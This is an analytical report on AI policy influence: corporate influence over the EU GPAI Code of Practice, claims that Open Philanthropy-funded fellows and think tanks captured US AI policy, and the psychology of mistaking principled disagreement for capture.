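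This evidence does little to show whether the experts or companies were the main influence. Suppose loss of control had a 90% chance of staying on the list if the experts were the main influence and a 50% chance if companies were. That favours the experts by 1.8 to 1. Suppose also that the chance of so many lighter duties was 80% if companies were the main influence and 40% if the experts were. That favours the companies by 2 to 1. Together, the two observations barely change the odds. The removal of discrimination from the list hardly helps, because it is likely under both explanations.

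The experts' priorities also don't fully explain the change, because the same panel had twice required companies to assess discrimination. A preference they held all along can't explain a change between December and March unless something else changed too. Perhaps companies and the Commission influenced how much the experts cut by pushing for a shorter, simpler code, and the experts then chose what to cut based on their priorities and their reading of the law. This fits the drafts better than either explanation alone, though it is still a guess.

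If large developers used their responses to the second draft to ask for discrimination to be removed from the list of risks, and the drafters used their wording, the case against the companies would be much stronger. A legal opinion from the AI Office in early 2025 would instead suggest an honest change in how the drafters read the Act. In their statement, the chairs asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and a protected channel for whistleblowers, which is some evidence that they weren't working for industry.

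Critics also won a partial reversal. After the protests of March 2025, discrimination and privacy moved from an optional list to one that signatories must draw on. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and Michael McNamara welcomed the result in a joint statement. They said that the process had struck a balance between industry and civil society despite considerable pressure from lobbying and geopolitics. If companies had controlled the code, they probably would not have allowed even this reversal. But they lost little by it if they can consider discrimination and then decide that it falls outside the definition.

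### Applying the code in 2026

Under the Act, the obligations behind the code have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The value of the final compromise depends on how companies apply it. If several signatories assess discrimination as a systemic risk, the second route works. If all of them consider it and reject it in a sentence or two, the critics were right that rights had become optional in practice. The AI Office can compare the signatories' reasons even where the public can't, because it receives their risk reports.

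Company safety frameworks give early but limited evidence of what the code changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared several of them with the code's rules on identifying risks, but the versions from Anthropic and OpenAI predate the final code.

The chairs recommended reviewing the code about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases, so the first regular review would fall in 2027. Discrimination may need to be reconsidered by then, because the drafters left it off the compulsory list in March 2025 partly because they expected other laws to deal with it. Some of the EU's digital rules were up for renegotiation in the Digital Omnibus in autumn 2026. If the final deal weakens the protections the drafters were relying on, that reason for leaving discrimination off the list will be weaker too.

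## Did philanthropic money capture AI policy for catastrophic-risk priorities?

Critics of the EU code mostly suspected companies of pushing discrimination down the list of risks, while the best-known complaint in Washington has been about a charitable funder that wanted catastrophic risk at the top. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that its network would draw lawmakers away from rules for AI products already in use, and so help companies with ties to the funder.

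### The complaint

The fellowship is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and pays for them to work in policy for a year or two. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for all three senators leading Chuck Schumer's push for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

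Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and $15.5 million in spring 2023 to the RAND Corporation for work on AI and biosecurity. In April 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a licensing plan that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan wasn't final.

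Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would give AI one burst of attention and then move on. If he was right, time Congress spent on extinction risk would leave less time for present harms.

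The ethics objection would stand even if no fellow had ever changed a senator's mind, because conflict-of-interest rules are meant to make proving influence unnecessary. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, said that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from. Neither man was alleging a crime, since a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay fellows' salaries.

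### The replies

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme doesn't pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that after about ten weeks of part-time training, fellows and hosts talk and match if both want to, then decide together what the fellow works on. One fellow helped run a federal programme that gave out free COVID tests. Zwetsloot also said that Horizon turns down donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes.

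Some outside evidence suggests that the fellowship is open to people with differing views on AI risk. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. The past hosts listed in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) include the Foundation for American Innovation, whose executive director is a critic of effective altruism. But Bordelon found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said that ideological diversity was valued and no particular worldview was expected. The wording about shared interests can still attract people who already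 prioritise those risks, even if nobody screens the applications.

Horizon's best defence is that very few people in Congress understand the technology. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), Travis Moore, who founded a rival fellowship called TechCongress, recalled that when he was a congressional aide, nobody in Congress could answer his questions about a cybersecurity bill. He asked a big technology company instead, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". The shortage has lasted, and *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, though one was about to. An office that gave up its fellow would probably rely more on lobbyists.

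Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a later Politico article, that a focus on catastrophic risks didn't dismiss other research, and that people had called the group's work on pandemics speculative until COVID-19 arrived. The pandemic is a good example of a neglected risk that turned out to be real, but it doesn't show whether AI is another one.

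### How the money built a field

The fellowship was a small part of a much longer effort. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing extreme AI risks at $330 million by 2023, close to the $336 million that AlgorithmWatch reported. The grants paid for conferences, new organisations and the training of young researchers, in a field that had no university courses or credentials of its own.

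Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined the AI safety field's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its members now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so the community keeps contributing to debates about AI wherever they take place. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which summarises the study, highlights the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a fairly small group's outsized influence on policy.

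This suggests that money can shape an agenda without anyone lobbying. When ChatGPT made officials want advice on AI risk, many of the people ready to give it had trained in a field that one funder had largely paid for. But the same thing would happen if a funder correctly foresaw a problem and trained experts before governments needed them. Ahmed and colleagues didn't study rival communities in depth, so their work can't show whether this community gained its influence through unusual funding, better arguments or good timing.

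Relying on one funder is risky in itself, since grantees can't easily ignore its wishes. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes AI safety as a "one-donor field" until government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, told Politico that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016, and that the funder had not paid it to work on existential risks. Two other biosecurity researchers spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation from groups that fund their organisations.

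Such fear is a sign of the funder's power, whether or not the funder would ever have punished anyone. It is the best evidence so far that the money itself changed an agenda, though the agenda was that of research organisations, not Congress. Connell's claim is easy to test, at least partly, by comparing the centre's topics and wording before and after 2016.

### How the sums compare

| Who paid | What for | Amount |
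|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Work on extreme AI risks, up to 2023 | $330 million |
| Open Philanthropy | CSET, 2019 and 2021 | $97 million |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND, spring 2023 | $15.5 million |
| Good Ventures, also run by Moskovitz and Tuna | Horizon, 2023 | $11.8 million |
| Two nonprofits focused on catastrophic risk | Direct lobbying, last three months of 2023 | Just under $200,000 |
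| Companies and other clients | Lobbying on AI, 2023 | 3,410 hirings of lobbyists |

Some of these grants may overlap, so the rows can't be added up. The first row also includes a lot of technical research that has little to do with Washington. The Good Ventures figure, from the Washington Examiner, is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. It would cover a year's base salary for over 100 fellows at the 2023 rate.

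Philanthropists have spent far less on ordinary lobbying. Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* identifies the two nonprofits as the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety. The number of hirings comes from Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, which counts a lobbyist once for each client and found that it had more than doubled in a year. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in January 2026 that specialist AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had steadily increased their lobbying but still spent much less on it than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

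Companies have also paid for congressional staff. In late 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI fellows in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money, and a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI had suggested the program. Two of the six fellows went to Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, and Horizon contributed $150,000 to the program. Companies also pay for aides' trips. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Texas to meet companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Sludge, 2026) found that another group, whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and the investment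 firm Andreessen Horowitz, has taken aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London.

By the 2026 elections, AI money was also going to candidates. In the opinion piece *AI Is the New AIPAC*, Andrabi (2026) accuses companies such as Anthropic of powering a deceptive spending boom, and shows an AI-funded advertisement for Representative Valerie Foushee. In 2023 Foushee had called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". She may have changed her mind since, or the donors may have wanted something else from her, but AI money does not necessarily back the people most worried about catastrophe.

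People disagree most about how much money supports work on AI's present harms. Raji thought the civil rights groups working on AI were badly outmatched, and the economist Robin Hanson called the funding for AI policy fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided". Samuel Hammond, an ally of the catastrophic-risk camp, replied that billions of dollars had gone into "woke" politics over three years, a category that covers far more than AI. A useful comparison would count only money meant to influence AI policy, including what general civil rights groups spend on it.

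### Does the case meet the requirements for proof?

A critic who claims capture has to show that AI policy shifted away from a stated public-interest standard and that the funder's actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The critics do have an earlier agenda to compare against. Campos and Schiff note that AI ethics had had "unusual success" for an emerging technology, and that government documents on AI strategy very commonly gave it large sections. People who worried about discrimination therefore had a place on the agenda to lose. But a government can give a topic space in a strategy document much more easily than it can pass a law. The critics also judge the agenda by how well documented a harm is and whose rights it affects. Someone who judged it by expected harm could consider the same change an improvement.

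Policymakers in Washington probably talked more about catastrophe in 2023. At a Senate hearing that September, Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Representative Ted Lieu wondered why the tech-funded groups that warned him about catastrophe so rarely asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. But nobody has measured how much time Congress took away from present harms. Hung and colleagues' count of federal documents can't show this either, because it gives only totals for the whole six years.

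The grants, the fellows and Alstott's plan are all on record, though what the accused party did is usually the hardest thing for critics to document. The funder's aims are also public. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving employee, describes the team's remit as roughly to increase the amount of talent working to prevent catastrophes. This shows that the funder wanted more people working on these risks, but regulatory capture would also require it to have knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest, and the evidence suggests it believed it was serving that interest.

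The argument for capture is weakest on whether philanthropic money caused the change in priorities. In the six months after ChatGPT came out, thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and the heads of the leading companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Any of these could have alarmed a senator who had no contact with Horizon fellows. But they weren't all independent of philanthropic money. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy a few months earlier.

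Another problem is selection, because offices choose whether to take a fellow, and a senator already anxious about biological weapons is more likely to want one who understands them. Even if every office with a fellow talked constantly about catastrophic risks, the fellows might have had very little influence.

### What the offices with fellows did

Blumenthal's licensing plan, written with the Republican senator Josh Hawley, is the proposal closest to what the critics feared. His spokesperson wouldn't say whether the fellow had worked on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly urged Congress to require licences, so Blumenthal could have got the idea elsewhere. The plan didn't get far. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported in spring 2024 that IBM, Meta and their allies were telling lawmakers that strict safety rules would hand America's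 lead to China. Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI, called licensing "the wrong path", and Lieu, who had once said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent.

Schumer's lieutenants didn't act as if their fellows were in charge. Rounds said in December 2023 that AI-assisted biological warfare kept him up at night, but he was unwilling to slow American companies much while Chinese companies raced ahead. Young told Politico in 2024 that the steps the government had already taken were largely appropriate. A fellow on the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on a semiconductor and research law.

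Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act. Many effective altruists support keeping advanced chips from China, but so do national security hawks, and Banks could easily have proposed the act for the hawks' reasons.

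The network's most plausible success was outside Congress. According to Politico, RAND played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Shortly before the order, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told colleagues that its analyses had "informed" an executive action expected from the White House. RAND says it doesn't let funders influence its findings. Officials may have used its work because it was good, in which case the money paid for persuasion. The order also covered present harms, so catastrophic risk didn't displace them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

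Congress did little about either kind of harm. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported in September 2024 that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI was moving. In 2026, FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* described members of the House still asking their leaders to act on "warning shots". This inaction is good evidence that the philanthropic network didn't control legislation, but weaker evidence that it didn't shape the agenda, because lawmakers could have focused on extinction during their one period of interest in AI and still passed nothing.

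The executive branch has since turned against effective altruism. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a series of attacks on the movement by Trump officials that September, and David Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In a recent Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so lawmakers who take up the subject now may simply be responding to voters.

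### Can sincere believers capture an agenda?

Funding can lead to agenda capture even if the funder gains nothing financially and every fellow believes what they say. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers activists who value safety more than the public does. A subsidy can change who advises lawmakers without changing what anyone believes. If a rich donor pays for fifty sincere people to advise Congress and nobody pays for fifty equally sincere people with other worries, lawmakers will hear a skewed sample of opinion.

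Whether philanthropic money captured AI policy depends on how many other routes into government there were. TechCongress had sent nearly 100 fellows to Congress by late 2023, with money from the Ford and Knight foundations among others, and the science association placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across government that year. Horizon was therefore one of several programmes supplying experts, although it supplied a large share of those who specialised in AI. Its fellows may also have lasting influence. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the institute to donors, says that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. That is a good result for a programme meant to fix a shortage of experts, but it would also worry a critic of the funder.

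Financial interests would strengthen the case against the funder. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board but had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president.

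Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into his philanthropy. If he does, he won't get richer, but his foundations will have more to spend when Anthropic does well. Even a sincere funder could therefore come to see Anthropic's success as good for the world, and become slow to support rules that threaten it. The promise doesn't cover Karnofsky, whose household presumably stood to gain.

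One way to test for this is to look at policies where safety and profit seem to conflict. Licensing is only a partial test, because people disagree about who would benefit. Raji thought it would protect the leading companies from competition, while Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it would burden them and spare smaller developers. Altman supported licensing, as we would expect if the network was serving OpenAI. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it, saying that it "looks like picking winners". Researchers whose organisations had Open Philanthropy grants were promoting it at the same time, which we would not expect if the network's purpose was to serve Anthropic.

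### What record would settle it?

The most useful study would compare offices that had Horizon fellows with similar offices that didn't. Fellows and hosts choose each other, so the best comparison group is offices that wanted a fellow but lost them to another host. Researchers would classify each office's bills, letters and hearing questions on AI from before and after the fellow's arrival, without knowing which offices had fellows.

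Suppose the share of AI work dealing with catastrophic risk rose from 10% to 40% in congressional offices with Horizon fellows and from 10% to 35% in the others. The fellows would account for about 5 of the 30 percentage points, and the news or some other common cause would account for the rest. If the share in the other offices rose only to 15%, the fellows would account for about 25 points. The Washington Examiner counted fifteen Horizon fellows in congressional offices, so one unusually busy senator could distort the result. Researchers would need data on several years of placements, probably including those in federal agencies.

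Comparing Horizon fellows with those from other programmes would help separate the effect of the funder from the effect of having any expert in the office. The comparison is difficult because the programmes share money. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which also places technical staff in government.

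Even a large effect could be the result of good advice. To tell the difference, investigators would need the fellows' drafts and emails, the funder's grant agreements and any messages between Horizon and its fellows about particular bills. Evidence that a fellow who chose to work on bias had lost support, or that Horizon had steered its most alarmed applicants towards the offices writing AI laws, would count heavily against the funder. If fellows often gave advice the funder disliked and kept their places, that would count in its favour. Congress could start this record by requiring every outside-funded fellow to disclose who pays them and which bills they work on, which is slightly more than Skaggs asked for in 2023.

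## How is principled disagreement mistaken for capture?

The people behind the Horizon fellowship thought they were helping Congress understand a neglected danger, while their critics thought a rich donor was buying lawmakers' attention. Sincere people can disagree this sharply about which AI risks should come first, and the losing side often alleges capture. Some of these charges are true, but people who lose an argument over priorities also have motives to believe it was rigged.

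### Who says that a process was captured?

Yackee studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. To identify which ones industry had captured, she asked interest groups that had taken part rather than deciding herself. Groups involved in the same rulemaking disagreed, even though she had given them the same definition of capture. Groups that got less of what they wanted were more likely to say capture had occurred. She thinks some groups may use the word to discredit a rule they dislike.

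Her results don't show which groups were right. Losing could make a group see capture where there was none. But if an industry really had captured a process, its opponents would also lose, and they would be right to complain. The shared definition also left room for honest disagreement. Capture usually means diversion from the public interest, and a patients' group and a drug company can sincerely disagree about how much testing the public interest requires. AI governance probably leaves even more room for such disagreement, because many of its bodies have no statute defining their purpose.

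Yackee's study is most useful for deciding how much weight to give an accusation. If, hypothetically, losing groups alleged capture in 90% of captured processes and 60% of honest ones, a loser's complaint would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise a 50% probability of capture only to 60%. If winning groups alleged capture in 30% of captured processes and 5% of honest ones, a winner's complaint would have a ratio of 6 and would raise the same 50% to 86%. A catastrophic-risk group's complaint that its own funder had too much control over a summit would therefore deserve close attention.

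### How each side describes the other

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of language models. The four replied that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's better recommendations, such as systems for identifying synthetic media (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Their reply also linked the institute to a vision in which people "colonize space, and create trillions of digital people" (quoted in Axbom, 2023).

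In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also said that the letter's priorities benefited "the supporters of FLI", as the institute is known. But the four had reasons that didn't depend on anyone's motives. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, published the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which attributes harms to the people and companies that deploy automated systems. If that is right, it makes sense to regulate those people and companies first, whoever paid for the letter.

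In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

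Sacks thought state regulation was hurting start-ups, while Gebru and her co-authors wanted regulators to do more about companies' existing products. Yet both accused people of fearmongering for warning about catastrophe.

People who worry about catastrophe also explain their opponents' views by motive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says she thinks their essay is popular "primarily because people would like it to be true". But she includes herself among those people, and she goes on to criticize what she sees as the essay's main flaws.

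People who look for a compromise are treated the same way. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) say that people who accept that AI does harm but still want to use it responsibly often become defensive or righteous. They add that they are criticizing the systems and companies, not users' ethics.

Motives can be worth discussing. Schneier on Security (2023) warned that business revenue drives some factions in the AI debate and national security drives others, and that lawmakers who miss the "subtext" may misjudge the consequences of regulation. But lawmakers who consider only motives will overlook any good reasons a faction has for its position.

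### Different priorities from stated premises

A disagreement is easier to recognise as principled when people state their premises. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out four. They think advanced AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they want many defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one.

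They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think making each company's models safe won't be enough and society must also be able to withstand misuse. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence. They give less weight to slowing AI progress, which some of the industry's strongest critics treat as the main way to keep people safe.

Someone who expects AI to improve itself very quickly would probably put loss of control first, because institutions might not have time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously enough to plan regular trials of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In an early trial, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The two sides can argue about such results without speculating about each other's funding. If later agents produced research that experts accepted, Kapoor and colleagues would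 have reason to change their priorities, and continued failure would give their opponents reason to change theirs.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't always describe their opponents as those opponents would. For example, they say one camp believes superintelligence is "all powerful", but a person can fear an AI-assisted pandemic without believing that. In an earlier article, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had observed that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

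### Why people suspect bad motives

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward used the term naive realism for the conviction that we see the world as it really is. This conviction leads us to expect reasonable people with the same information to agree with us. If they don't, we look for something that has distorted their judgement, such as self-interest or pressure from their friends. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that we trust our own introspection, which rarely reveals bias, but don't trust other people's.

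In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (1995), Robinson, Keltner and colleagues asked 23 liberal and 20 conservative Stanford students about the death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man who was hit by a car as he fled a group of white pursuers in New York. On a 100-point scale of sympathy for Griffith's side of the story, the two groups differed by 9 points. Both groups guessed that they differed by about 36. Sixteen politically neutral students guessed 41, so people outside a dispute can also overestimate how far apart the two sides are.

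The same researchers asked campaigners on abortion how much political orientation had shaped people's views. On a 7-point scale, the anti-abortion campaigners rated its influence at 2.2 for themselves, 4.4 for their own side and 5.1 for their opponents. The abortion-rights campaigners showed the same pattern more weakly, with ratings of 3.8, 4.3 and 4.6. These were small samples of students, and on a few questions about abortion law the two sides differed at least as much as the students had expected.

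People sometimes overestimate how self-interested others are. In one study that Pronin, Gilovich and Ross review, people overestimated how much payment would influence blood donors. But suspicion of other people's self-interest can also be accurate. In another study, students predicted how many flowers they and others would buy for charity. They were roughly right that self-interest would limit what others bought, but wrong that it would hardly affect their own purchases. An accuser may therefore be right about an opponent's self-interest and still miss their own.

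In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked people in conflicts what motivated each side. "Love" means attachment to one's own group, and "hate" means hostility to the other. The table gives average ratings, which are comparable only within a row.

| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
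|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 American Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

In another sample of Israelis, those who saw Palestinians as driven more by hate were somewhat less willing to negotiate. The correlation was fairly weak (−0.23) and doesn't show whether the belief or the unwillingness came first.

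Among 331 Americans, those without an incentive rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those offered money for an accurate assessment reversed the pattern, rating hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70. They may just have guessed which answer would pay, but they also became slightly more hopeful about a resolution. By contrast, Waytz and colleagues report in a supplement that asking Israelis to take the perspective of a typical Palestinian, or to imagine how that person cared for their family, did not reduce the bias.

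*The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025) found the same asymmetry in two samples of more than 600 Americans each. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more negatively, but they didn't judge their own party's motives more positively. The studies couldn't show that feeling threatened caused the negative judgments.

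None of these experiments involved AI policy, where most opponents don't hate one another. Waytz and colleagues also use "bias" to mean a tendency, not a proven error, so the other side's motives may really be worse. Still, people who believe AI could kill them, or is already harming them, probably feel threatened, so they have reason to be cautious about their first explanation of why someone disagrees.

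### Two fields that rarely work together

Mistaken views of people you seldom meet are harder to correct. In Roytburg and Miller's 2025 study of AI safety and AI ethics, most co-authorships were between researchers in the same category, and only 609 of the 6,442 papers used keywords from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps it takes to get from one researcher to another through shared co-authors. They found that 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the two fields are further apart than chance would explain.

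The study's claim that the links between the fields depend on a few people is less convincing. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but they also lay on 52.9% when the labels were assigned at random. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors.

The study's co-authorship data suggest that many researchers have rarely worked directly with the people they criticise. The data don't show whether people read or respect one another's work, and the study didn't measure what either field thought of the other's motives. Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and propose joint conferences and shared tests. One test would require a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups fairly.

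### Does an interest make a claim insincere?

Many accusations of capture rely on a short argument: "They gain from this claim, so it isn't sincere, so we can ignore it."

People often gain from what they say about AI, whichever camp they belong to. Anthropic might gain from strict rules if smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply, although it would have to obey the rules too. Sacks's fellow venture capitalists might gain from lighter rules. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, an AI company, when she criticised the pause letter. Kapoor and colleagues were launching a research organisation when they called resilience neglected. If gaining from a claim were enough to disqualify it, we would have to ignore all of them.

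Gaining from a position doesn't show that someone holds it insincerely. People who fear human extinction apply for jobs preventing it, so their salary may be a result of their belief. The gain can also shape what people sincerely believe. An executive whose company would profit from licensing may find the case for licences unusually convincing and argue for it sincerely. The potential profit is a good reason to check the executive's evidence, but it doesn't show that the executive is lying.

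An insincere person may still make a sound argument. A dishonest executive might point out that training doesn't reliably give a model the goal its makers intended, and cite experiments that anyone can repeat. We can judge that argument without trusting the executive. But if the executive says that an unreleased model can break into banks and lets nobody test it, we have only the executive's word, so the executive's honesty matters a great deal.

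A speaker's interest is a fair reason to discount their testimony if they would probably have said the same thing whether or not it was true. The discount should be larger if the speaker chose which results to reveal or if nobody else can check them. The Center for Progressive Reform notes that corporate interests submit most of the outside research that American agencies receive when they propose rules, and that companies submit it to support the policy they want. An agency that gets a reassuring study from a chemical's manufacturer should ask for the data, not assume the chemical is harmful because the manufacturer says it is safe.

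If you thought there was a 10% chance that a model was dangerous, and you give its maker's warning no weight, your estimate should still be 10%. Many people who dismiss a warning as marketing go further and treat it as a sign that there is no danger.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sincere disagreement and capture can occur in the same dispute. The economist Bruce Yandle explained how with his theory of bootleggers and Baptists, named after two groups that both liked bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists provide a moral case that makes a law easier for politicians to support, and the bootleggers profit from the law. The two groups don't need to make a deal or even like each other.

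The R Street Institute accepts that many of the safety advocates it casts as Baptists are sincere, and that people in the industry may share their concerns. Once lawmakers are worried about AI, a large company can use its technical knowledge to influence details such as which developers a rule covers, so that more of the cost falls on its rivals. R Street thinks intense competition gives leading developers a motive to do this, and estimates that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

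R Street concludes that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the rule directly, but that ignores whether the safety advocates were right. Suppose a large company successfully lobbies to remove an exemption for small developers from a licensing rule, and the change leaves the public worse off than before but still better off than with no rule. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture.

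In that case, people who call the rule capture and people who say it is needed would both be right. Finding out who removed the exemption would be more useful than arguing about whether the safety advocates were sincere.

The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory fits other AI priorities equally well. Governments that want computing power for their universities may be the Baptists in an alliance with companies that sell chips. R Street itself favours private governance through insurers and industry standards bodies, which both sincere believers in free markets and companies that just want fewer rules can support.

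### Three checks before alleging capture

Before alleging capture, an accuser can write down the other side's reasons and ask someone on that side whether the summary is fair. Kapoor and colleagues would object to the summary "they think AI is overhyped", because their first premise is that AI will be transformative. In the experiments on motives, rewarding people for accuracy helped but asking them to imagine an opponent's life didn't, which suggests making this check a test that people can fail. Each camp could, for instance, predict how the other would rate ten AI risks and publish its predictions beside the real answers.

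The accuser can also look for people who hold the same view without the same interest. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google to warn about AI, so a wish to promote Google's products doesn't explain his warning. This check is harder in a small field where one funder has paid for much of the work, because few experts are independent of that funder. The check also can't show that a view is correct, since disinterested people make mistakes too.

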